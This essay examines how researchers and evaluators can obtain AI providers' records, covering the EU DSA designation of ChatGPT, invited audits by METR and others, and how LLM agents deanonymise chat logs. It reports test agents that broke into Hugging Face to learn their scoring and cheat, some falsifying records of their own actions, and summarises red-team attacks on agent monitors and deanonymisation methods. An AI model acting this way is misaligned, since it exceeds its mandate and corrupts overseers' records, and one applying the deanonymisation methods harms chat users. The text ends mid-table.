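The designation is based on a figure of 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. According to Creatives Unite's *Commission*, a news report on the decision, this is the number of people who used ChatGPT's search function over the six months to 31 March 2026. Many conversations never involve a web search. Suppose the teacher in Tern's log had asked for ferry times at turn 12, and Tern had looked them up online. At turn 37, she sent the message containing the warning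 that Tern missed, and Tern replied without searching. If the Commission had designated Tern on the same basis as ChatGPT, it would be unclear whether a researcher could request turn 37.

OpenAI could argue that its duties stop at search. Besides the user figure, it could cite how the Commission has treated other companies. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking and not its messaging (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). It designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because 51.7 million people a month used Channels, its broadcasting feature (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). A Commission source also told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*) that ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can redirect people to a website. An ordinary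 chat about loneliness does not redirect people to a website.

Researchers have a good argument that their access should extend beyond ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine read the designation decision as not separating ChatGPT's functions. Article 34 of the DSA requires a provider to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and they think there is a case that the chat function is one. The Commission also appears to want room to look beyond search. Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) reports that the designation lets the Commission investigate the functions behind the service and, where applicable, "any related system".

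The comparison with Snapchat and WhatsApp is also weaker than it looks. WhatsApp keeps channels and private messages in separate parts of the app, so a regulator can cover one without the other. ChatGPT, however, can search the web in the middle of a conversation about something else. If researchers received only the turns that involved a search, they would lack the context to interpret them. For example, they could not tell whether ChatGPT had missed a warning three messages earlier.

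The broader reading therefore seems more sensible, at least for conversations that include a search. It is less clear whether it holds for chats without one, which probably include many of the most personal ones. A cautious applicant might request only conversations with at least one search, which would be easier to defend but would leave out those chats. Coimisiún na Meán will probably have to decide first, when someone applies, and OpenAI could then take the question to court.

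### Which records could a request obtain?

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this gap by reading the word narrowly to mean ready-made sets of anonymised and aggregated numbers. On that reading, the Lisbon team would get only a count of how often the crisis line was displayed in each language.

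However, the delegated act's examples of data that researchers can request include individual users' engagement histories, comments and other interactions, the results of A/B tests, and data on content moderation systems, "including changelogs". Seiling and colleagues think a request could even cover internal documents about how a company made its decisions. But the drafters had social networks and online shops in mind, so applying the list to a chatbot takes some interpretation.

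| Record | What a vetted researcher could plausibly get | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | Data behind the risk assessment; results of A/B tests; technical descriptions needed to understand other data | Internal reports are not "data" |
| Fine-tuning records | Tests that compared a new version with the old one; probably not the training examples or reward weights | Trade secrets; too remote from the search service |
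| Guardrail specification | Moderation rules and a history of changes to them; perhaps not exact thresholds | Users could learn to evade the filters |
| Chat logs | Pseudonymised conversations and their safety scores, in a secure environment | Ordinary chats fall outside the designation |

A/B tests are a promising place to start because the delegated act names them. A vetted researcher could ask for results like those OpenAI had before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and look for signs that users had rewarded flattery. The weights on the reward signals are much harder to get, because a researcher would have to connect them to a systemic risk and overcome a strong trade secret objection.

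For the Lisbon project, the best request would cover the text of conversations near the threshold, the score for each message, the language, and whether a crisis line appeared. The team would not need users' names or network addresses. A request this narrow is easier to justify as proportionate and gives the provider fewer grounds to object. Because conversations near the threshold are rare, the provider would have to search millions of conversations to find them.

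### What has happened so far

Researchers have had the right to public data since February 2024, but providers have responded unevenly. Seiling and colleagues counted 8 questions on Snap's application form and 55 on Meta's. Some researchers said platforms had rejected them for living outside the EU, although the law has no such condition. Others said platforms repeatedly made them narrow their projects, or gave them data with errors.

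The Commission has opened proceedings against X, Meta, TikTok and AliExpress, partly over suspected failures to give researchers public data. AliExpress made binding commitments in June 2025, and in October the Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok.

The Commission has reported a final decision on researchers' access against only one of the four, X. It fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025, about 17 months after its preliminary findings. This was the first fine under the DSA, but only part of it was for obstructing researchers, because the decision also covered failures in X's advertising archive. The decision on researchers' access concerned public data, and the Commission has yet to test its powers on a refusal to hand over private records.

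Applications for non-public data opened at the end of October 2025. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and advocacy group, applied in the first week. It wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at the AI Overview, the machine-written summary above the links. The group suspects these summaries are taking readers away from news sites. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* says the group had already filed a request in February 2024, about chatbots and the European elections, and then waited 20 months for the rules to take effect.

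It is unclear whether AlgorithmWatch's request about Google succeeded. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on 4 September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was already using its vetted access. Twelve days later, in the talk that Bruns reported, Weller said the coordinators had approved no applications for non-public data. Weller's account is probably more reliable, because the talk dealt directly with the state of applications and AlgorithmWatch's own announcement describes only a request.

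A Dutch team has published an unusually frank account of its failure. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe how they applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They sent the application to the Dutch coordinator, but Coimisiún na Meán made the decision, and rejected it on 19 February 2026. The application had failed on five of seven counts:

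- proof that they qualified as vetted researchers
- independence from commercial interests
- security and confidentiality
- the need for the data and the time frames
- how they would publish results without exposing personal data

Some of this was avoidable. The team could not prove its status because its documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. But its members had published on Article 40, and two of them had taken part in a pilot of the process. They concluded that an application is a legal procedure which a university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer should help to prepare. Many small research groups will not have that much help. A refused applicant in Ireland also has only 14 days to ask for a review, according to the Law Reform Commission's updated text of the *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009).

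Few researchers have applied for data access anywhere in the EU. Germany's coordinator received eight applications by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six of them, PPC Land reports. By 19 May 2026, coordinators across the EU had received 49, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Some of those concerned AI features. The low number may reflect the effort of applying more than a lack of interest. Because the companies are concentrated in Ireland, one regulator has to assess most of the applications.

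A researcher who applied for ChatGPT data on 4 January 2027 could expect a decision around the end of April, if Coimisiún na Meán kept to the 80 working days. The rules could change after the Commission reviews how the DSA has worked, which it must do by November 2027. It began collecting views for the review on 4 December 2026. Scott reports in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (2026) that people have only six weeks to respond, so the consultation will close before any researcher gets a decision on ChatGPT.

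### Outside the EU

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations requiring online services to give information to independent researchers studying online safety, but researchers cannot yet rely on this power. In September 2026 a taskforce set up by Smart Data Research UK, a public research programme, was still proposing steps towards a secure system of access. Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, says the taskforce found significant barriers to research on subjects such as children's wellbeing.

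Voluntary access has been shrinking, and companies can end it whenever they like. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research service in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024.

Researchers in Canada and the United States appear to have no comparable right. Canada's Bill C-63, introduced in 2024, would have let a new Digital Safety Commission accredit researchers and order large online services to give them data. The bill died in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session. In the US, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have required platforms to share data with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved. Senators introduced versions in 2022 and 2023, and neither became law.

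For now, a researcher in Toronto or Chicago who wants ChatGPT's records has a better legal claim in Dublin than at home. The project would have to concern risks in the EU, so it could examine how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users in Portugal but not in Canada or the United States.

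## What happens when the company sets the terms of access?

While researchers waited for the EU's coordinators to approve their applications, a few outside evaluators gained much more access by invitation. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic showed them AI agents' written reasoning, internal research data and an unpublished risk report. But the companies chose the evaluators, agreed the questions with them and kept the right to remove confidential details from what the evaluators published.

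### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing models and data. Hugging Face could study the intrusion from its side, but only OpenAI had the agents' transcripts. These recorded each agent's actions and its "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

OpenAI let in two people from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They planned to stay for two days but spent six there, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions the investigators had agreed with OpenAI. These covered the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration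 and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed.

The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on a shared message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were using the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment and did it anyway. Their reasoning suggested that they mainly wanted to learn how their test was scored, because many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. Someone without access to that reasoning could reasonably have guessed that they wanted to steal the answers.

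The investigators also found that in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. This is another reason for an auditor to compare an agent's log with records kept elsewhere, such as the server logs at the school that uses Tern.

OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. That is a sensible way to reconstruct an attack, but it cannot show how many agents used the board without joining the attack. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR then drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted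 for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other auditors could use this check when they have two sets of records that should match.

The investigators could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it even to its own researchers. This was probably a wise precaution, but it meant nobody could rerun the situation to see whether the model would do the same.

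The agreement also excluded how training had produced the agents' behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned fixes would work. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, although the agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that date. According to The Decoder, METR had proposed that a full investigation should try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check the developer's fixes, which could take weeks or months. OpenAI gave access to its interaction logs for this incident, but not to the fine-tuning records that might have explained the behaviour.

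The logs were too long for three people to read, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). The investigators used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to have AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report except the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report, and cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR stated that OpenAI had made no other cuts that were important to the report's conclusions.

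A footnote in the report is more worrying. METR wrote that during the investigation it was aware its work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. It said this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its findings. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but a redaction statement covers only what the company removed, so readers cannot know what the evaluator chose to leave out.

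### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic took much longer, and the public saw less of the evidence. The assessment examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic treats a large enough speed-up as an early warning of danger.

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time evaluators inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

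METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

METR could also compare two versions of the same document. In the public version, from August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator.

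The public sentence may have been accurate, but it didn't reveal how close the company was to 2, or that the company was unsure which side of 2 it was on. Testing Claude from outside could not have revealed this either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

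METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the assessment for themselves. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

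That table is much better than silence. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to weigh it. A one-line conclusion leaves out a lot if the experts who saw the evidence could reasonably disagree about it. Cotra (2026), one of the Hugging Face investigators, had made a similar argument in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity. The essay argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young to have standard claims that an auditor could verify, and that standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

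This does not mean that METR was lenient with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Anthropic gave METR access again three months later. METR's *Updates* also describe two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that companies use to monitor their agents, one at Anthropic in March and one at OpenAI in October. Both exercises found new weaknesses. The outsiders could not have tested these systems without access from the companies, because the systems run only inside the companies.

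### Who decides what evaluators publish?

A right to redact confidential facts is narrower than a right to approve a report. Suppose an evaluator concludes that Tern's self-harm threshold of 0.80 is too high. A provider with only a right to redact could remove the number but not the criticism, while a provider with a right of approval could block both.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But in October Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), both companies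 were still asking for strict control on 5 October, and Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not apply to all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed secret details, and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

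OpenAI's answer matches what METR had described in August. Anthropic's is harder to reconcile with METR's November assessment. By Anthropic's account, METR should have decided what to publish because the two had worked together for years, yet Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence. Perhaps Anthropic meant that METR controlled its conclusions but not the confidential facts behind them. The approval right over newcomers is more troubling, because a new firm has the least reputation to protect it in a dispute with the company giving it access.

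According to Reuters, the companies mainly feared that evaluators working inside one company would take its secrets to a rival. This is a fair concern, and outsiders also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

The negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second rule would make it harder for the same experts to compare companies. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR said no company had editorial control, though each could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed. Companies have therefore accepted this narrower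 right at least once.

### Evaluators on the inside

An **embedded evaluator** is an outsider who works inside a provider with access like an employee's. In September 2026, Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both said they would welcome embedded evaluators. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, backed a letter in reply. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the letter set conditions the companies would need to meet before evaluators were embedded.

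Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, two weeks before METR finished its assessment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises METR "employee-like access" and says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment and desks and could use internal tools, but Anthropic could still require redactions.

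Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But its first embedded evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. According to a report that Stan cites, Anthropic is paying the firm and admitted when it announced the deal that evaluation should not work this way.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" and says the group insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour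 such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Critics noted that this was less than Altman had offered. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's voluntary decision to invite them, but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. If so, six researchers could spend four months at OpenAI without answering these questions, though Apollo is free to tell the public why.

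| Evaluator and host | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | 3 people, 6 days | Agents' transcripts and messages; nine researchers | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | About 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks | Internal research data; private risk report; about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had |
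| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | 6 people | Internal tools and company equipment | METR publishes; Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November | 6 people, 4 months | Training, evaluations and internal use of models, within set limits | Public reports; Apollo may explain its limits |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced in November | 6 weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce reports to OpenAI and the public |

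### Staff who talk to evaluators

Employees can also tell evaluators which records exist and what they mean. An employee who is unsure what is safe to share will probably say less, and the evaluator won't know what it has missed. OpenAI's November protocols include a section on discussions with employees. A rule naming the topics staff may always discuss would help both evaluators and staff.

### When a company says no

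A company that invites evaluators can also refuse them. In September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, so it could not require Anthropic to submit the model. By contrast, the European Commission can order a provider to open its model for evaluation.

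People in Britain feared that testing the most advanced models would become a matter for Washington alone. The American evaluator, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the US Commerce Department and is supposed to be independent. But according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A company that can choose between government testers might reasonably prefer the one with better security or more expertise, but it could also prefer the one least likely to embarrass it.

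### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers will never work inside OpenAI. They can test the public product, but only under terms of service written for customers. These terms forbid users from bypassing OpenAI's safety measures and let the company suspend accounts that break the rules. That makes sense as a defence against misuse, but a researcher testing whether a safeguard works has to try to bypass it.

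Suppose a student opens an account with Tern for a study and sends 500 messages in the voice of someone in distress. Tern's provider may see only an alarming account and close it. The study would end halfway through, and the student would lose the saved conversations. The student might also worry about being sued for breach of contract, one of the risks that NTIA listed.

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who tested its models in good faith and reported what they found responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, the company could let an independent body approve applicants,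 or offer a fair appeal to anyone it had suspended.

The companies have since permitted some outside testing. Anthropic in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 opened "bug bounties" that pay people to find ways around certain safeguards, such as those against help with biological weapons. Participants have permission to attack the model, but the company chooses the participants and the target, so a bounty for biological risks does not protect the student testing Tern's crisis line.

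Even a perfect safe harbour would secure only black-box access. The student could show that Tern missed a warning, but not that its score was 0.62 or that anyone at the provider had considered a lower threshold.

### Is an invitation worth having?

Speed is an advantage of voluntary access. METR and OpenAI reached their agreement 16 days after the period under investigation ended, and METR published its findings four weeks later. In December, the European Commission, which has legal powers, was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies about escaped agents. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Commission, which may have to prove a breach of the law, while METR did not. But investigators who arrive early can question staff who still remember the events and obtain logs that might be deleted before a later order.

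Invited evaluators also saw material that a formal request might have missed. Unlike an applicant under the Digital Services Act, METR did not have to name every dataset in advance. When it noticed a gap, it asked for more and got it within days. OpenAI's researchers explained how they had assembled the data, and people give that kind of help more willingly to evaluators they have invited than to investigators.

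Evaluators become dependent on the companies that give them access. METR depends on them mainly for the access itself, rather than for money. It refuses payment and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, so it could withstand losing any one company's goodwill financially. But no other organisation can supply OpenAI's transcripts, and METR admitted that its wish to see companies issue more invitations had influenced its drafting. Smaller evaluators that also need the fees are in a weaker position. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long warned of catastrophic risks from AI.

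Voluntary access also leaves out any company that declines to take part. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in its risk assessments, but not xAI, one of the two companies with the lowest scores in the 2025 transparency index. If the more careful companies grant access and the less careful ones refuse, the public will learn most about the companies it worries about least, and all the bad publicity will fall on the companies that took part. Even a cooperative company therefore has a reason to want the same rules for everyone. An Illinois law goes some way towards this by requiring the largest developers to commission independent audits from 2028, according to Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

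The 2026 invitations were most useful for questions about the models themselves, such as why agents attacked a website or whether AI was speeding up research. By the participants' accounts, none of the arrangements was set up to examine ordinary users' conversations. The transcripts METR read came from OpenAI's own tests, so METR did not need to consider users' expectations of privacy. An evaluator who wanted to know how often ChatGPT misses signs of suicidal intent would have to ask for records that contain users' private information as well as OpenAI's confidential information.

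## Can chat logs be made anonymous?

A provider can strip most names, phone numbers and addresses from a chat log. Making the log anonymous is much harder, because what people say about their lives can identify them without any of those details. AI agents that search the web have made this kind of identification easy. Nobody has yet shown how to remove the risk by editing conversations while keeping everything an auditor might need.

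### How providers remove identifiers

The simplest tools look for patterns, such as the @ sign in an email address or the run of digits in a phone number, and use short rules to replace the matching text with "[EMAIL]" or "[PHONE]". Names follow no such pattern, so many tools find them with named-entity recognition, in which a model trained on labelled text marks words that appear to name people, places or organisations. Some newer tools have a language model read the whole message and mark anything that might identify the writer.

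All of these tools miss some personal information. OpenAI uses a model called Privacy Filter to remove it before human reviewers see a chat. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI warns on its page about the model that Privacy Filter can overlook uncommon identifiers and remove too little when there is not much context. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) introduces another detector and, for the same reason, advises against relying on it alone.

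The automatic removal that WildChat's makers used also missed some sensitive information. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) recounts that later studies found this information in the published dataset and that the makers then removed it. But they could not remove it from copies that other people had already downloaded.

Even a perfect detector of names and numbers would miss other details that could identify someone. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes this problem in participants' conversations with chatbots, which the researchers considered publishing with the participants' consent. They could easily replace an address with a placeholder, but not a career history. They give the example of someone who became an assistant professor in 2018, started a popular online course in 2020 and took a leadership job in industry in early 2023.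 The researchers masked the course topic and the company, but the dates alone might be enough to identify the person.

### Three harmless details

Suppose the teacher in Tern's log sends another message, and the provider removes the names of her school and island. The message now reads: "I teach chemistry at [SCHOOL]. The ferry was cancelled again, so I missed choir. I haven't really made friends since I moved here from Wales last winter."

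The log also records that she is in Tasmania. With some invented figures, a reader could narrow the search like this:

| What the reader knows | Share of the remaining group | Expected number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches chemistry in Tasmania | | 200 |
| Depends on a ferry | 1 in 40 | 5 |
| Moved from Wales last winter | 1 in 50 | 0.1 |

The last figure is the number of people who would fit all three details by chance. The teacher fits because she wrote the message, and there is about a 90% chance that nobody else does. The calculation assumes the details are unrelated, so that ferry users are no more likely than other teachers to come from Wales. If the school's website welcomed a new chemistry teacher from Wales, the reader would have her name and could link it to everything else she told Tern.

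A name detector would miss all three details. The provider could delete them by hand, but her recent move and her lack of friends are also reasons to take her earlier message seriously. An auditor who never saw those details might think Tern's classifier was right to give "everyone would manage fine without me" a score of only 0.62.

### The AOL release

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users, with a number in place of each user's name. Two New York Times reporters identified one of the users from her searches. OpenAI (2025) cited this as evidence that de-identification has limits, in a court brief opposing the New York Times and others.

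Twenty years later, an attacker can use an AI agent to do the tracing that reporters once did by hand. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent with web search 40 of the AOL search histories, after excluding people who had searched for their own names or pasted in their CVs. The agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public records.

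The researchers picked histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, so their result does not show that a quarter of AOL's users are identifiable. But anyone who repeats the exercise can identify those 10 people and read whatever they typed about their health, debts or families.

### Agents that start with only the text

The most studied modern example is a set of 1,250 interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. An AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work, and Anthropic redacted some of the details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found that 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists mentioned published work. An agent with web search then found the publications mentioned in six of those 24. Some were dissertations, which have only one author, so a correct match identifies the interviewee. Each attempt took about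 four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

Li notified Anthropic the day after the release. Anthropic defended the release on the grounds that the participants had consented to publication of their raw transcripts. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard", so it was not defending redaction as a way to make text anonymous.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews and judged that it had identified nine people correctly and two wrongly. These scientists were unusually easy to identify because they had described research that anyone can look up. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants, so neither team could be certain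 of a match or count the people a better attacker would have found.

To get a test with known answers, Wen and Li had a language model write 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves by name on a Reddit forum. They removed the names, blocked search results from the forum, and told 15 model set-ups to identify each person. The best five set-ups identified 47% to 48% of the people. Without web search, three models identified 15% to 28% using only what they had learned in training, so an attacker with a copied log may not need an internet connection. But everyone in the test had a public profile, and many chatbot users have left much less about themselves online.

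The agents' confidence was also a fairly good guide to whether they were right. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those proposed with high confidence. Someone searching a million chats for people to blackmail could therefore keep only the high-confidence matches.

There is much less evidence from ordinary chats. Ko and colleagues selected 30 conversations with privacy-relevant content from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions by at most 12 users in their own group. They masked the names, email addresses and file paths, then gave all 30 conversations to an agent together. The agent correctly named one person by combining clues about affiliation, research topic, location and career dates. It could only narrow most of the other conversations down to a broad group of people.

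This suggests that the risk of being identified from a single ordinary chat is well below the rates for scientists and people who introduce themselves on Reddit. But if an agent could identify the writer of even one chat in a thousand, a release of 20 million chats would expose the writers of 20,000 of them.

An auditor's own tools could also identify someone by accident. Ko and colleagues gave models two invented tables of ten people each, with one person in common, and asked for a routine business analysis using both. Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 70% to 80% of cases without being asked, and GPT-5 did so in 0% to 25%. A privacy instruction reduced Claude's rate to 7% but made it slightly less likely to complete the task.

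An agent told not to identify anyone may still find a person's name and leave it out of its report. Wen and Li gave their agents this instruction, and in 37% of the cases where an agent then withheld the name, its searches had already retrieved it. An auditor who uses an agent to sort chat logs should therefore check what the agent searches for as well as what it reports.

### Attackers who already know something

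An attacker may start with a list of named people and look for their anonymous writing. Lermen and colleagues tested this with 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The people in the test had publicly linked their two accounts, and the researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers.

In the attack, a language model first summarised what each person had revealed about themselves. The researchers converted the summaries into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and kept the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile. One model picked the most likely account from those 100, and a stronger one checked the match and gave a confidence score. When the researchers set the minimum score so that 99% of the attack's answers were right, it found 45% of the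 people. An older method, first used to identify people from Netflix film ratings, found 0.1%.

People who link their accounts publicly probably take less care over anonymity than most, so the 45% figure is likely too high for other users. A second experiment is more relevant to chat histories because it shows how quickly the risk grows with the amount of text. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' film discussions into two sets and tried to match each user across them. With the cut-off set so that 90% of answers were right, they matched 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

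This complicates safety audits that need each user's chats to stay linked, because a month of nightly chats with Tern contains far more clues to the user's identity than any one chat.

Deleting the codes that link a user's chats only partly solves this. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who holds users' earlier chats and knows which account wrote each one. The attacker then receives new chats without account details and compares them with the old ones.

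In WildChat, the attack correctly linked at least one new chat to the right account for up to 10% of users. In a dataset of conversations with coding agents, it did so for 50% to 75% of users, though that test had only about 30 users. At these settings, the attack also wrongly matched up to 10% of people who were not in the earlier data. Rewriting the chats in a uniform style gave users little protection. Even without any earlier chats, the researchers could group conversations by probable author much better than chance.

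These matches lead to an account, not a name. They matter most if the attacker is the provider, another company with the same person's chats, or a thief who has copied both datasets. Honest researchers use similar methods. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people write stories with chatbots, linked WildChat conversations that seemed to come from one person using several network addresses, but did not try to identify anyone.

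For many users, the most worrying reader would be someone who knows them. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker who knows three facts about a person and wants to learn the rest. After a commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure service had removed identifiers from patient descriptions in medical exam questions, the attacker could still recover 74% of the information. That figure measures the share of facts recovered, not the share of people identified, and the test did not use chat logs. But if a teacher's chats mention that she is Welsh, sings in a choir and takes the ferry, a head of department who already knows these facts would not need an AI agent to recognise her.

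### The cost of stronger redaction

Wen and Li also compared several ways of protecting a transcript. They chose 143 of their invented interviews that at least one of 12 attackers had identified, edited them, and ran the attacks again.

| Change to the text | Characters changed | Average share identified |
|---|---|---|
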